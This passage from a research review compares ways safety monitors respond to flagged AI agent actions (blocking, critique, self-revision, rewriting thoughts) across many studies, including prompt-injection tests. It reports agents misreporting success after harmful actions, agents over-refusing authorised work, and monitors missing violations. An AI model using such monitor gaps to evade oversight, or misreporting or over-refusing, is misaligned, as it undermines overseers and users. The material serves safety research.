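| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewrite by a second model | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers averaged 4.70 for usefulness. The "fixable" column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which nearly all answers failed, whichever model wrote them.

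The paper's abstract mixes the two columns. It gives 96.9% for the rewrite and 49.1% for the retry, both on all eight dimensions, but its 86.6% for self-repair covers only the five fixable ones. Comparing these figures directly puts self-repair 10 points behind the rewrite and 37 ahead of a plain retry. On all eight dimensions, self-repair is 37 points behind the rewrite and 11 ahead of the retry. On the five fixable ones, it is 10 behind and 7 ahead. By either measure, the feedback helped only modestly compared with a plain retry.

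The rewrite passed most often but lost 22% of the usefulness. It also changed the original text more, with an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.87 for self-repair (1 means the same content). This fits the expectation that a full rewrite is only as good as the model that writes it. In the clinic example, the office would get a report that passes the monitor but is less informative.

The 96.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because the rewriting model was instructed to satisfy the same eight dimensions that the evaluator graded, and its answers averaged 7.24, just above the pass mark. None of the treatments improved the scores for transparency, accountability or inclusivity, so the rewritten answers apparently passed because of their scores on the other five. Self-repair and retry had almost identical average scores, 6.71 and 6.72, so the feedback helped more answers pass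 without raising the average.

Self-repair sometimes made an answer worse. Verma and colleagues report a rate of 12.4%, but this is a share of only the 169 answers that still failed after self-repair. The 21 answers that got worse are about 5% of all 426. They also report no significant loss of usefulness from self-repair (p = 0.177), but they compared it with the retries instead of the original answers. Average usefulness after self-repair was still slightly higher than that of the original answers.

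Verma and colleagues work for Responsible AI Labs, which sells the system. They used the company's own evaluator to decide which answers passed and GPT-5.2, one of the four models tested, to judge usefulness. They acknowledge that they still need to check the evaluator against human experts.

### The same system on tool calls

In a separate experiment that tested actions, Verma and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. They ran all four models on each scenario, for 1,600 runs per condition.

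| Condition | Unsafe executions |
|---|---|
| No guard | 10.6% |
| Check on the agent's text only | 8.1% |
| Check on each tool call, with blocking | 7.7% |
| The same, plus revision of blocked plans | 7.1% |

The paper's headline result is a 33% fall in the rate of unsafe executions, from 10.6% to 7.1%. Blocking alone reduced the rate by 27%. Adding revision prevented about ten more unsafe executions out of 1,600, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). For GPT-5.3, the rate rose slightly when revision was added, from 13.2% to 14.0%.

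The experiment could hardly have found a large effect because the agents attempted only 31 revisions. They never switched to a different unsafe call in those revisions, which is encouraging, but with so few attempts the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 9%.

The guard doesn't seem to have reduced useful work much, though the reported figures are inconsistent. The paper's text gives task completion rates of 70% to 71%, while a chart gives 34% to 38%, without explanation. In both sets, the rates vary little across conditions. No agent in the experiment was hostile, so it tests the response to honest mistakes and careless compliance.

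### Letting the agent repair its plan

Sun and colleagues tested their three-way monitor (proceed, refuse or revise) on legitimate tasks that also contained an attacker's instructions. They paired each of 51 tasks with each of 40 attacker instructions, giving 2,040 cases, and placed the attacker's text either in the user's request or in a tool's output. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool even once, and the user's task as successful only if the agent completed all of it.

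The monitor is Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that Sun and colleagues trained on example critiques from GPT-5.4. They also tested two other monitors in the same loop, Qwen3.5-9B without this training and TS-Guard, which another team built. The table averages the published results over four agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1) and both positions of the attacker's text.

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
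|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% |
| TS-Guard | 8% | 16% |
| Small model, untrained | 5% | 26% |
| Small model, trained to ask for revisions | 10% | 69% |

All three monitors stopped most attacks, but only the trained one helped the agent complete users' tasks. The other two mostly led it to refuse. With TS-Guard, Qwen3-32B refused in 89% of cases when the attack was in the request and 95% when it was in a tool's output, and it completed about 1% of tasks. It also completed almost no tasks without a monitor, because the attacks succeeded. TS-Guard's effect on task completion is clearer with Kimi-2.5. When the attack was in a tool's output, Kimi-2.5 completed 58% of tasks with no monitor, 31% with TS-Guard and 75% with the trained monitor.

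The trained monitor let through about twice as many attacks as the untrained one. In 100 attacked tasks, it would allow roughly five more attacks and save 42 more tasks. On these figures, the trained monitor is the better choice only if a successful attack does less than about eight and a half times as much harm as a lost task. An office that risks publishing patients' names might well prefer the monitor that refuses.

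Sun and colleagues allowed up to three revisions per step, but agents rarely needed that many. Of 1,885 requests for a revision, 93% led to a final decision after one new proposal, and 2.5% used up the limit. The final decision could be a refusal, so these figures don't show how often agents recovered, but they suggest that a few retries are enough. On the 51 tasks without any attack, the agent did almost as well with the trained monitor as without it.

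Feedback doesn't always help the agent complete its task, though. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) present TS-Guard, which they designed to send feedback to the agent instead of ending the task. They report that the system cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10% under attack. But when Sun and colleagues ran the same system with Kimi-2.5, completion fell from 58% to 10% with the attack in a tool's output.

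The two teams used different agents, which may partly explain their conflicting results. Sun and colleagues also describe the feedback in *ToolSafe* as a generic hint to try a safer tool, while their own monitor's feedback specifies what to drop and what to keep. Each team's monitor performed best in that team's own test, so the ranking is weak evidence. The comparison between the trained and untrained versions of one small model is stronger evidence, because the agents, tasks and feedback loop were the same.

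A monitor small enough to run on a phone gave a smaller gain. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) used it to guard a Qwen3.8-27B agent on 110 phone tasks, many with attacks planted on the screen. When the monitor blocked an action, the agent received feedback and continued the task. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, and fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the monitor interrupts halfway still counts as partial. The study didn't test a version in which a block ended the task, so we can't attribute the gain to revision alone.

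Ordinary mistakes were harder to fix than those caused by planted instructions. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and changed the environment so that an easy shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also contains other history that should stay. Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked each action.

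| Outcome of 45 tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Ended after two failed retries | Not applicable | 2 |

The monitor turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, while the other 15 unsafe runs stayed unsafe. It also halted the successful run mentioned earlier, which cancelled out the gain in safe completions. In a separate test of single actions, the same monitor was right 79.9% of the time overall but only half the time on actions from tasks like these. The weak result therefore reflects the monitor's low accuracy on these tasks more than the value of revision, and it is a rough estimate because so few runs changed.

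When retries run out, the system can hand the task to a human instead of ending it. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the guard permanently blocks the tool call and alerts a person, who receives the full interaction history and all the feedback so far. This limits the number of attempts without losing the work already done, provided that someone is available to take over.

Some of the lost work comes from the agent's own caution. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) added rules derived from 461 earlier failures to the instructions Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, received before acting. Nothing intercepted its actions, so the experiment doesn't test a response to a flag, but it shows what happens when an agent has to decide for itself how much of a task to give up.

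The test ran 100 programming tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, three times with the rules and three times without. With the rules, runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent lost legitimate work in 55 of the 300 runs with the rules. In 29 of those, the rules also prevented something bad. Safety did not improve in another 25, and it got worse in one.

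In another 100 runs, the rules prevented bad behaviour without losing any legitimate work, so blanket refusal doesn't explain all of the improvement. Three human reviewers judged every run, but they could see from the transcripts which runs had the rules. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to carry on safely once a rule applies. A critique that names the part of the task worth keeping might help.

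### Small models that correct a larger one

In the approaches above, the agent chooses the new action. An overseer can instead train a separate model to make corrections, an idea that began with written answers. *Aligner* (2024) introduced a small model that corrects a larger model's finished answer. When comparing usefulness, the judge was told to ignore safety so that a safe but empty correction would not look like an improvement. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects the answer as it is being written. The small model checks each sentence, copies it if it is good and rewrites it if not, and the larger model continues from the corrected text.

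Correcting an answer sentence by sentence limits how much the small model has to write and stops an early error from shaping the rest. The equivalent for an agent would be to correct each action before it runs. One of the prompts in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) does this by giving a separate revision agent the user's request, the planned actions and a risk analysis, and having it write a new sequence of actions. In the worked example, the original plan is to heat an electronic device in a microwave, and the revised plan is to put the device on a table. The new plan is safe but doesn't heat the device. A more capable editor might have worked out why the user wanted it warm.

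In 2025, Changyue Jiang and colleagues introduced Thought-Aligner, a model with 7 billion parameters that corrects an agent's thoughts and leaves the actions to the agent. A "thought" here is the short text that an agent writes before an action, such as "I need to delete the old backups to free some space". Thought-Aligner rewrites that text, and the agent then chooses an action that follows from it. This method falls between an overseer edit and self-revision, because the overseer writes the reasoning and the agent writes the action.

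Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, adapted the method to agents that operate a desktop through screenshots. Collecting examples of dangerous behaviour on real computers would be slow and destructive, so they built a text-only simulated desktop and used it to produce 24,383 training examples. About 61% were unsafe thoughts with corrections, and the rest were safe thoughts to leave alone. For illegal content, the corrected thought is a refusal. For an operation that can't be undone, it is a decision to stop and ask, and it must also call for a check first, such as reading a file before deleting it.

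The experiments compared the corrector with three alternatives on six agents. The first, GuardAgent (unrelated to AgentGuard), writes a small program to check each action and ends the task if the check fails. The second, Thought-Aligner, can't read images, so it received text descriptions of the screenshots. The third was a general model about ten times the size of the corrector, with the same instructions but no special training. RiOSWorld and OS-Harm are sets of risky desktop tasks. The table averages the published rates over the six agents.

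| Defence | Unsafe runs on RiOSWorld | Unsafe runs on OS-Harm | Harmless tasks wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 27% | Not applicable |
| GuardAgent | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| Thought-Aligner | 42% | 26% | 62% |
| Large model with instructions only | 53% | 20% | 8% |
| MirrorGuard | 12% | 2% | 5% |

The small trained corrector beat a much larger general model, so training mattered more than size. But a corrector can do badly outside the setting it was trained in. Thought-Aligner was trained on structured tool calls, and on ordinary desktop tasks it stopped harmless work more often than not.

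The last column shows wrongful refusals on 39 harmless tasks, not completed work. Zhang, Dai and colleagues used this measure because the agents could complete so few of the tasks within the step limit, even without a defence. The count would not include cases where a corrected thought made the agent work slowly or take pointless steps.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, tested the successor to Thought-Aligner on task completion as well as safety. They built tasks in matched versions that use the same tools and workflow. One version looks risky but the user has authorised it, and another looks routine but leads to something forbidden. An agent that merely reacts to alarming words will do badly on both versions. They trained the successor, a 14-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the agent's thoughts, steering it away from forbidden actions and back towards authorised work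 it was about to refuse.

Across ten agent set-ups, the rewriter raised completion of authorised tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points and blocking of forbidden actions by an average of 5.4 points. Yang and colleagues also tested alternatives to the rewriter on four of the agents, with the following average results.

| Defence | Authorised tasks completed | Forbidden actions blocked |
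|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 90% |
| Rewriter without special training | 46% | 87% |
| Thought-Aligner | 42% | 94% |
| GuardAgent | 27% | 96% |
| Trained rewriter | 56% | 97% |

The trained rewriter and GuardAgent blocked almost the same share of forbidden actions, but agents with the rewriter completed twice as many authorised tasks. This is weaker evidence for rewriting over blocking than it first appears, because most of the gap did not come from how the defences responded to flags. With no defence, the agents completed only 32% of the authorised tasks, largely because they refused the rest. GuardAgent lowered that figure by 5 percentage points, while the rewriter raised it by 24 by persuading agents not to refuse. A monitor that only checks proposed actions has nothing to flag when the agent declines to act.

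Rewriting can also make a careful agent less safe if the rewriter's judgement is worse than the agent's. GPT-5.5 on its own blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions. When a model without special training rewrote its thoughts, that fell to 87.6%, because the rewriter removed justified caution. Even the trained rewriter lowered GPT-5.5's overall safety across all types of task, from 99.4% to 95.5%. The trained rewriter also had an advantage because it was trained on tasks built to the same design as the test, although no test task appeared in its training data.

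The method relies on the agent's actions following from its thoughts, which they don't always do. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a fact on one screen makes an action on a later screen harmful. In one run, the agent wrote that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, confirmed the booking anyway, and reported success to the user. The agent had written down the conflict in at least 81% of harmful runs for DeepSeek-1017 at its default setting, 62% for Qwen3.8-Max and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A corrected thought that only mentions the danger may therefore not change the action. It probably has to contain a different decision, as MirrorGuard's "stop and ask" corrections do. The large drop in unsafe runs with MirrorGuard suggests that agents usually follow such corrections.

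### Separating the response from the monitor

A safety system can do well because its monitor notices more or because its response works better. Suppose a share u of runs end unsafely when there is no monitor. The monitor flags a share q of those runs in time, and the response makes a share r of the flagged runs safe. If the system creates no new dangers, the share of unsafe runs falls to

u(1 − qr)

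Comparing the totals with and without the system gives only the product qr, but an overseer needs to know r to choose between a rewrite, a revision and a block.

The MirrorGuard experiment allows a rough separation of detection (q) from the response to a flag (r). GuardAgent ends the task when it raises a flag, so its r should be close to 1, yet the unsafe share on RiOSWorld fell only from 59% to 56%. It must have caught about 6% of the unsafe runs there and, by the same calculation, about 19% on OS-Harm. It also stopped 22% of harmless tasks, so its flags were nearly useless on this kind of work. MirrorGuard's qr on RiOSWorld is about 0.81, so it recognised at least 81% of the unsafe runs. Its safety advantage therefore came mainly from better detection. It would have been at least as safe if it had ended the task each time it corrected a thought.

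The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from the desktop experiment by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan. The monitor changed the outcome of 2 of the 17 unsafe runs, so qr was about 0.12. If it failed to flag most of the other 15, rewriting or replacing the agent's actions couldn't have made those runs safe either.

False flags are a second difficulty, because most of these tests contain far more danger than ordinary work does. All 2,040 cases in the main test by Sun and colleagues included an attack, and every task in the *AGENTGUARD* experiment included a step meant to cause trouble. In ordinary use, most flags would be false, as the earlier calculation with Anthropic's error rates illustrated. In a separate test of recorded runs, the phone monitor in *MobileGrail* caught 76.2% of violations and blocked 15.7% of harmless runs at least once. When violations are rare, handling false flags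 well could matter more than handling real attacks slightly better, but only some of these experiments measured how responses affected harmless work.

A fairer comparison would start from a fixed collection of actions, some flagged correctly and some falsely, each saved with the state of the computer. Researchers could then apply each response from the same starting point and let the task run to its end. Verma and colleagues did the first half of this with their 426 answers, so their experiment, despite its flaws, is more informative about the three responses than the larger agent studies. None of the agent experiments here let a weaker model supply the next action, so they don't measure substitution. In all of them, the danger came from a mistake, a harmful request or an attacker's text, not from an agent trying to get past the monitor.

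Even with fixed flags, an agent might do better after a critique simply because it had a second try. In *RAIL Guard*, 79.8% of retries on written answers passed on the fixable dimensions without feedback, which suggests that the second try accounts for a large part of the effect there. For agents, Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of the second try from that of the critique by blocking actions as before but removing the explanation, the policy information and the suggested actions from the feedback.

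## Experiments on whether agents use the critique

Self-revision depends on the agent understanding the critique and acting on it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a monitor that predicts, before an action runs, what the action will cause and which safety rules it might break. They gave agents no prediction, advice that the agent had to ask for and could ignore, or an enforced check. The enforced check works like self-revision, with the prediction as the critique.

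The agents worked on digital workflows, such as filing a compliance report, and on simulated household tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash each served as the agent and also predicted the results of their own actions. The table averages the published results over the four models.

| Setting | Safety, digital (0 to 100) | Completion, digital (0 to 100) | Household tasks done safely | Tokens per digital task |
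|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 70.8 | 86.8 | 25% | 135,000 |
| Optional advice | 70.3 | 85.0 | 24% | 288,000 |
| Enforced check | 77.5 | 83.2 | 26% | 850,000 |

On digital workflows, the enforced check raised every model's safety score, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but lowered task completion for three of the four. On household tasks, Gemini completed more tasks safely (33%, up from 20%), but the other three models completed fewer. Agents with the enforced check also used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on digital workflows and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Much of the increase comes from feeding the history and the safety rules back in for each prediction and revision.

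Optional advice changed what agents did without making them safer on average. Agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of digital tasks, depending on the model. They then changed their action about nine times in ten, but the recorded rate of unsafe-to-safe corrections ranged from zero for GPT-5.6-Terra to 20% for Gemini. These rates have different denominators, and some of the original actions were probably safe already, so the gap doesn't mean most of the changes were mistakes. The wording of the advice may also have caused some needless changes. In one run, the agent received a risk score of zero and an instruction to come up with a safer action.

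Agents also treated a low risk score as permission, so an agent that trusts its monitor can commit violations the monitor misses. One agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a prediction before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The prediction listed no violations, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

### Separating the critique from the block

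Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback to separate the effect of the critique from that of the block. Three versions kept the monitor's verdict but removed the explanation, replaced it with irrelevant text (such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders), or replaced it with filler of about the same length. A fourth garbled the key words. A fifth reversed both the explanation and the verdict, so the system blocked actions the monitor had classified as safe and allowed those it had classified as risky. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on digital workflows.

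| Explanation given to the agent | Verdict used for blocking | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no prediction) | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Original | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

When the real critique was replaced with an irrelevant remark about folders, the safety score was 3.46 points higher and task completion was 10.49 points lower. The agent can't have learned anything about the risk from that remark, so the improvement over no prediction must have come from blocking the action and letting the agent try again. The real critique did help the agent complete its tasks.

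The 3.46-point difference in safety is weak evidence that useless text is safer than a real critique. Zhao and colleagues ran three separate baselines of the same agent without predictions, and its safety scores were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8, so a two-point difference can arise without any change to the system. Completion varied by only 1.2 points across those baselines, so the 10-point loss is much harder to attribute to chance.

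The reversed condition changed the verdict as well as the explanation, so its safety score of 90.1 doesn't show that the agent did better with false explanations. The monitor probably rated most actions safe, so the reversed system would have blocked most of the agent's actions. The safety score drops only for violations, and an agent that does almost nothing commits few of them. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition and 4.7 for completion. Testing whether agents believe a false critique would require reversing the explanation but not the verdict, and none of the five versions did that.

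For GLM, irrelevant, empty or garbled text also raised safety and lowered completion. For Gemini, all three lowered both safety and completion, so the content of the critique seemed to help Gemini act safely.

In another condition, the system ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result instead of a prediction. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more tasks. Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower on safety than with ordinary predictions. The test run also supplied the verdict on each action, so even Gemini's gain could have come from better blocking. A correct report on one action also doesn't cover the agent's later actions, some of which still broke the rules.

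### Correct feedback that models don't use

An agent may be right to ignore a fallible monitor. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback from a model that knows the answer. Claude 3.7 and three Llama models answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. The models had up to ten rounds.

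The models improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score they could have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points short of that score. Another model classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds. In 62.8% to 100% of these errors, depending on the subject and the version of Claude, the feedback was clear and correct but the model failed to use it. The 100% figures include AIME, where few problems were left to classify. The researchers found no link between this failure to use feedback and the model's confidence in its first answer or its familiarity with the topic.

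Detailed feedback still worked much better than only telling the model its answer was wrong. For Llama-4-Maverick, it added 26.7 points on AIME and 10.6 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that, of 842 revisions, 44% dealt with all of the feedback, 34% with some and 22% with none. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs who was supposed to decline off-topic questions. It answered one about painting, and after feedback pointing this out, it answered the question again in every later attempt, changing only which painting job it recommended.

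Models differ widely in whether they use the critique. On coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of the failed attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted the same code. Some revisions addressed all the feedback but failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. A monitor therefore needs to check the whole revised action, including the parts it hadn't objected to before.

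In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that later models, even those without special training in reasoning, could recover from errors planted in their reasoning.

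A current model needs an explanation when it can't work out the mistake by itself. In experiments by Yen and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher on coding tasks when it was told only that its code had failed than when it made five independent attempts. For Qwen3 Coder Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, the same bare verdict changed the score by at most 3.3 points. On tasks that require specialist knowledge, it raised the scores of six models by only one point on average. A capable agent could probably recover from a bare denial if it had mistyped a file path, but it is much less likely to guess a publication rule it has never seen.

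### When feedback does damage

Feedback can also make an agent abandon an approach that would have worked. In *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), a small critic model predicted whether an agent's run would fail. Given a step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or let the action stand and added a warning.

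On a set of questions that require several searches, the generic warning cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 36.7%. A more detailed warning, tailored to the situation, cut it further, to 24.7%. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to 49.7% with the generic warning and to 54.0% with the detailed one. The agent's own model wrote the detailed warnings without knowing the right answer, so the experiment doesn't test accurate critiques, but it suggests that explaining a mistaken flag can make its effect worse. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed, where agents often abandoned a correct answer and started searching again.

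Vasudev and colleagues give a simple condition for when intervening is worthwhile. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, g the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p × g − (1 − p) × d

In a trial on hard simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and ruined about 56% of those that would have succeeded. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points in the success rate, close to the measured 4.7. At the same rates of rescue and ruin, the success rate of an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks would fall by 29 points. The experiment measured task success, not safety, but the same calculation applies to monitors for rare unsafe actions, since most of their flags interrupt work that was going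 well.

### Security over repeated revisions

Each round of revision can also introduce new faults. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten secure programs over ten successive rounds. They did this separately for four kinds of request (speed, new features, better security and general improvement), producing 400 versions. The versions averaged 2.1 security flaws in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

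Asking the model for better security led to the fewest flaws, 38 distinct ones compared with 158 when asking for new features. But only 27% of the security rounds, mostly early ones, left the code more secure than before, and the code became less secure over the full ten rounds. The model often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. The paper's abstract also reports a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, but the results section doesn't show where that figure comes from.

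*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 revision chains had more flaws than the original code. Even with explicit instructions to strengthen security, the figure was 28.6%.

They then added an automatic scanner that rejected any revision with new detectable flaws. Hidden damage, such as the removal of a validation check that the scanner has no rule for, rose from 12.5% of cases without the scanner to 20.8% with it. When the system also listed the program's existing safeguards and rejected any revision that removed one, the rate fell to 2.1%.

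GPT-4o is an old model, and ten unsupervised rounds are far more than the two or three retries that most agent systems allow. Shukla and colleagues also used general requests, such as one to find and fix any security issues, and never told the model what was wrong. Neither study therefore shows that one specific critique makes an action less safe, but both give a reason to limit retries and ask for narrow changes. In the clinic example, the overseer could ask the agent to replace one table rather than to "make the report more private", which invites it to rework the whole document.

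### What to put in a critique

For the clinic report, a useful critique might state the rule (the office may not publish patients' names), the evidence (the appendix lists twelve of them) and a permitted alternative (a table of counts). This advice is for an agent that has made an honest mistake, since the same details could help a hostile one.

The strongest case is for stating the rule. On specialist tasks, Yen and colleagues measured how many of the requirements a model initially failed it then met in its best later attempt.

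| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with a fresh start each time | 36.5% |
| A bare verdict that it had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that didn't know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that knew the criteria | 73.8% |

A well-written critique didn't help if its author didn't know what the grader would check. Critiques from an automated monitor may not help either if the monitor flags actions for looking suspicious rather than for breaking a specific rule.

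*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models as tool-using agents on simulated customer-service requests. It compared a bare denial with feedback that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Blocked calls fell from 983 with the bare denial to 719 with the feedback, largely because agents stopped repeating them. With feedback, agents later met the missing requirement and properly carried out 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Both figures are low partly because many denied actions were forbidden outright. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13). The benefit is smaller than in the specialist tasks and resembles the modest gain from feedback in *RAIL Guard*.

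The evidence shows the agent which part of its work to change. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a model corrected grammar in Chinese sentences. When told only that its answer was wrong, it found slightly more of the real errors but also changed much more correct text. A critique that located and explained the errors raised its overall score on one test set from 19.0 to 46.4. Correcting grammar is very different from agent safety, but an agent told only that its report is unacceptable could make the same mistake and delete sections that were fine.

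*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. Most of the effect disappeared when the history showed a different failed call, which suggests that the models were largely copying text from the history. With small models, it may therefore be safer for the monitor to describe the problem than to quote the blocked command again.

The third element is an action that the agent is allowed to take. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that returns the relevant passage of a company's manual and suggests a permitted next call. If an agent tries to book a train too early, the monitor quotes the rule about checking the distance first and supplies the exact call that does so. The share of simulated banking tasks that Qwen3 completed correctly in all five runs rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of healthcare tasks rose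 from 23% to 92%. The stronger Qwen3.6 improved less, from 82% to 90% on the banking tasks. When monitors gave no such guidance, agents often kept repeating blocked calls. However, this monitor also reminds agents of unfinished steps and stops them from quitting early, so the gains can't all be attributed to the suggested call.

Sankar and colleagues also had software search for a permitted version of each blocked call. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, typically in two milliseconds. The agents never saw these suggestions, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same correction. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. The agents that found the correction may have been doing better anyway, but the gap is large enough to justify testing the suggestions properly.

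The agent also has to be able to carry out the suggested alternative. In one household task that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent then proposed pouring the water again, and this time the monitor rated the risk at 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

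## Code review research on who should write the fix

Software developers have long had to choose between explaining a fault to a colleague and fixing it themselves. In code review, developers other than the author read a change before it enters a project's shared code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) describes the usual process today. The author submits a change with a short description, and reviewers read it in an online tool when they have time. They comment, discuss the change with the author, and then accept it, reject it or ask for rework. If they ask for rework, the author updates the code and another round of review begins.

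On GitHub, a site for hosting code, authors submit changes as pull requests, which ask a project to merge their edits. A reviewer who finds a fault can describe it in a comment. The author then has to interpret the comment and write new code, and the reviewer checks whether the author understood. Since October 2018, reviewers have also been able to write the replacement lines themselves, as a "suggested change" that the author can add directly to the pull request.

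When a reviewer asks for rework, the author revises their own code in response to a critique, as an agent would revise its own action. A suggested change is close to an overseer edit, although the author has to accept it first. Replacing the agent with another model has a rough equivalent, since projects sometimes drop a pull request because another developer has solved the problem differently.

Code review is a useful comparison for safety monitoring because in both cases a checker examines the work before it takes effect and knows different things from the author. A reviewer may know the project's rules better, while the author usually has a better understanding of why the new code is written the way it is.

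A human author can argue with a reviewer's suggestion and refuse it, but an agent may never learn that an overseer edited its action. The author and reviewer also answer to the same colleagues, so both have a reputation to protect. A code review can take days, but a monitor needs to work faster because the agent has to wait for it before taking the next step. Most authors are also trying to write good code, so code review provides evidence about honest mistakes but very little about unsafe intent.

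### Suggested changes on GitHub

Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, collected 8,672 suggested changes from 2,852 pull requests in 46 GitHub projects. Two coders sorted the 2,332 suggestions that came with a meaningful comment in English. The table covers the 1,775 they agreed on.

| Purpose of the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| Improving code, for example by making it simpler or faster | 48.5% |
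| Documentation | 26.4% |
| Code style | 17.1% |
| Fixing a defect | 8.0% |

The coders disagreed about whether another 154 suggestions were improvements or fixes. Even if all of those were fixes, the share of fixes would rise only to about 15%. Most suggestions were also small. In 92.7% of the functions that Bouraffa and colleagues analysed, the suggestion did not change a standard measure of how hard code is to understand.

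Projects merged 76.2% of the closed pull requests that had a suggestion and 65.7% of those that had none. To allow for other differences between the two groups, Bouraffa and colleagues fitted a regression of the form

merged = β₀ + β₁ × (has a suggestion) + β₂ × (lines added) + … + β₈ × (author's role) + error

"Merged" is 1 for a merged pull request and 0 otherwise, so β₁ is the difference in merge rate associated with a suggestion, with the other listed features held equal. A second regression predicts the hours until someone merged or closed the pull request. The table shows some of the results. The figures for the author's role are relative to an author with no tie to the project.

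| Feature of the pull request | Merge rate | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Has a suggestion | +11 points | +104 hours |
| Each additional comment | −0.4 points | +40 hours |
| Author has contributed before | +34 points | −784 hours |
| Author belongs to the organisation that owns the project | +54 points | −881 hours |

The adjusted difference of 11 points is almost the same as the raw one. But the author's standing in the project matters several times as much as a suggestion does, and the regressions explain only 9% of the variation in merging and 7% in time.

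These results don't show that writing the replacement lines makes a pull request more likely to be merged. Reviewers choose where to make suggestions, and few would suggest line edits to a pull request they meant to reject. The comparison group probably includes many pull requests that nobody read closely. The regression adjusts for the size of the change and the author's role, but not for the quality of the code, the project or the reviewer's opinion of the work. The extra four days are just as hard to interpret, because a pull request open for a month has more chances to attract a suggestion than one merged within an hour.

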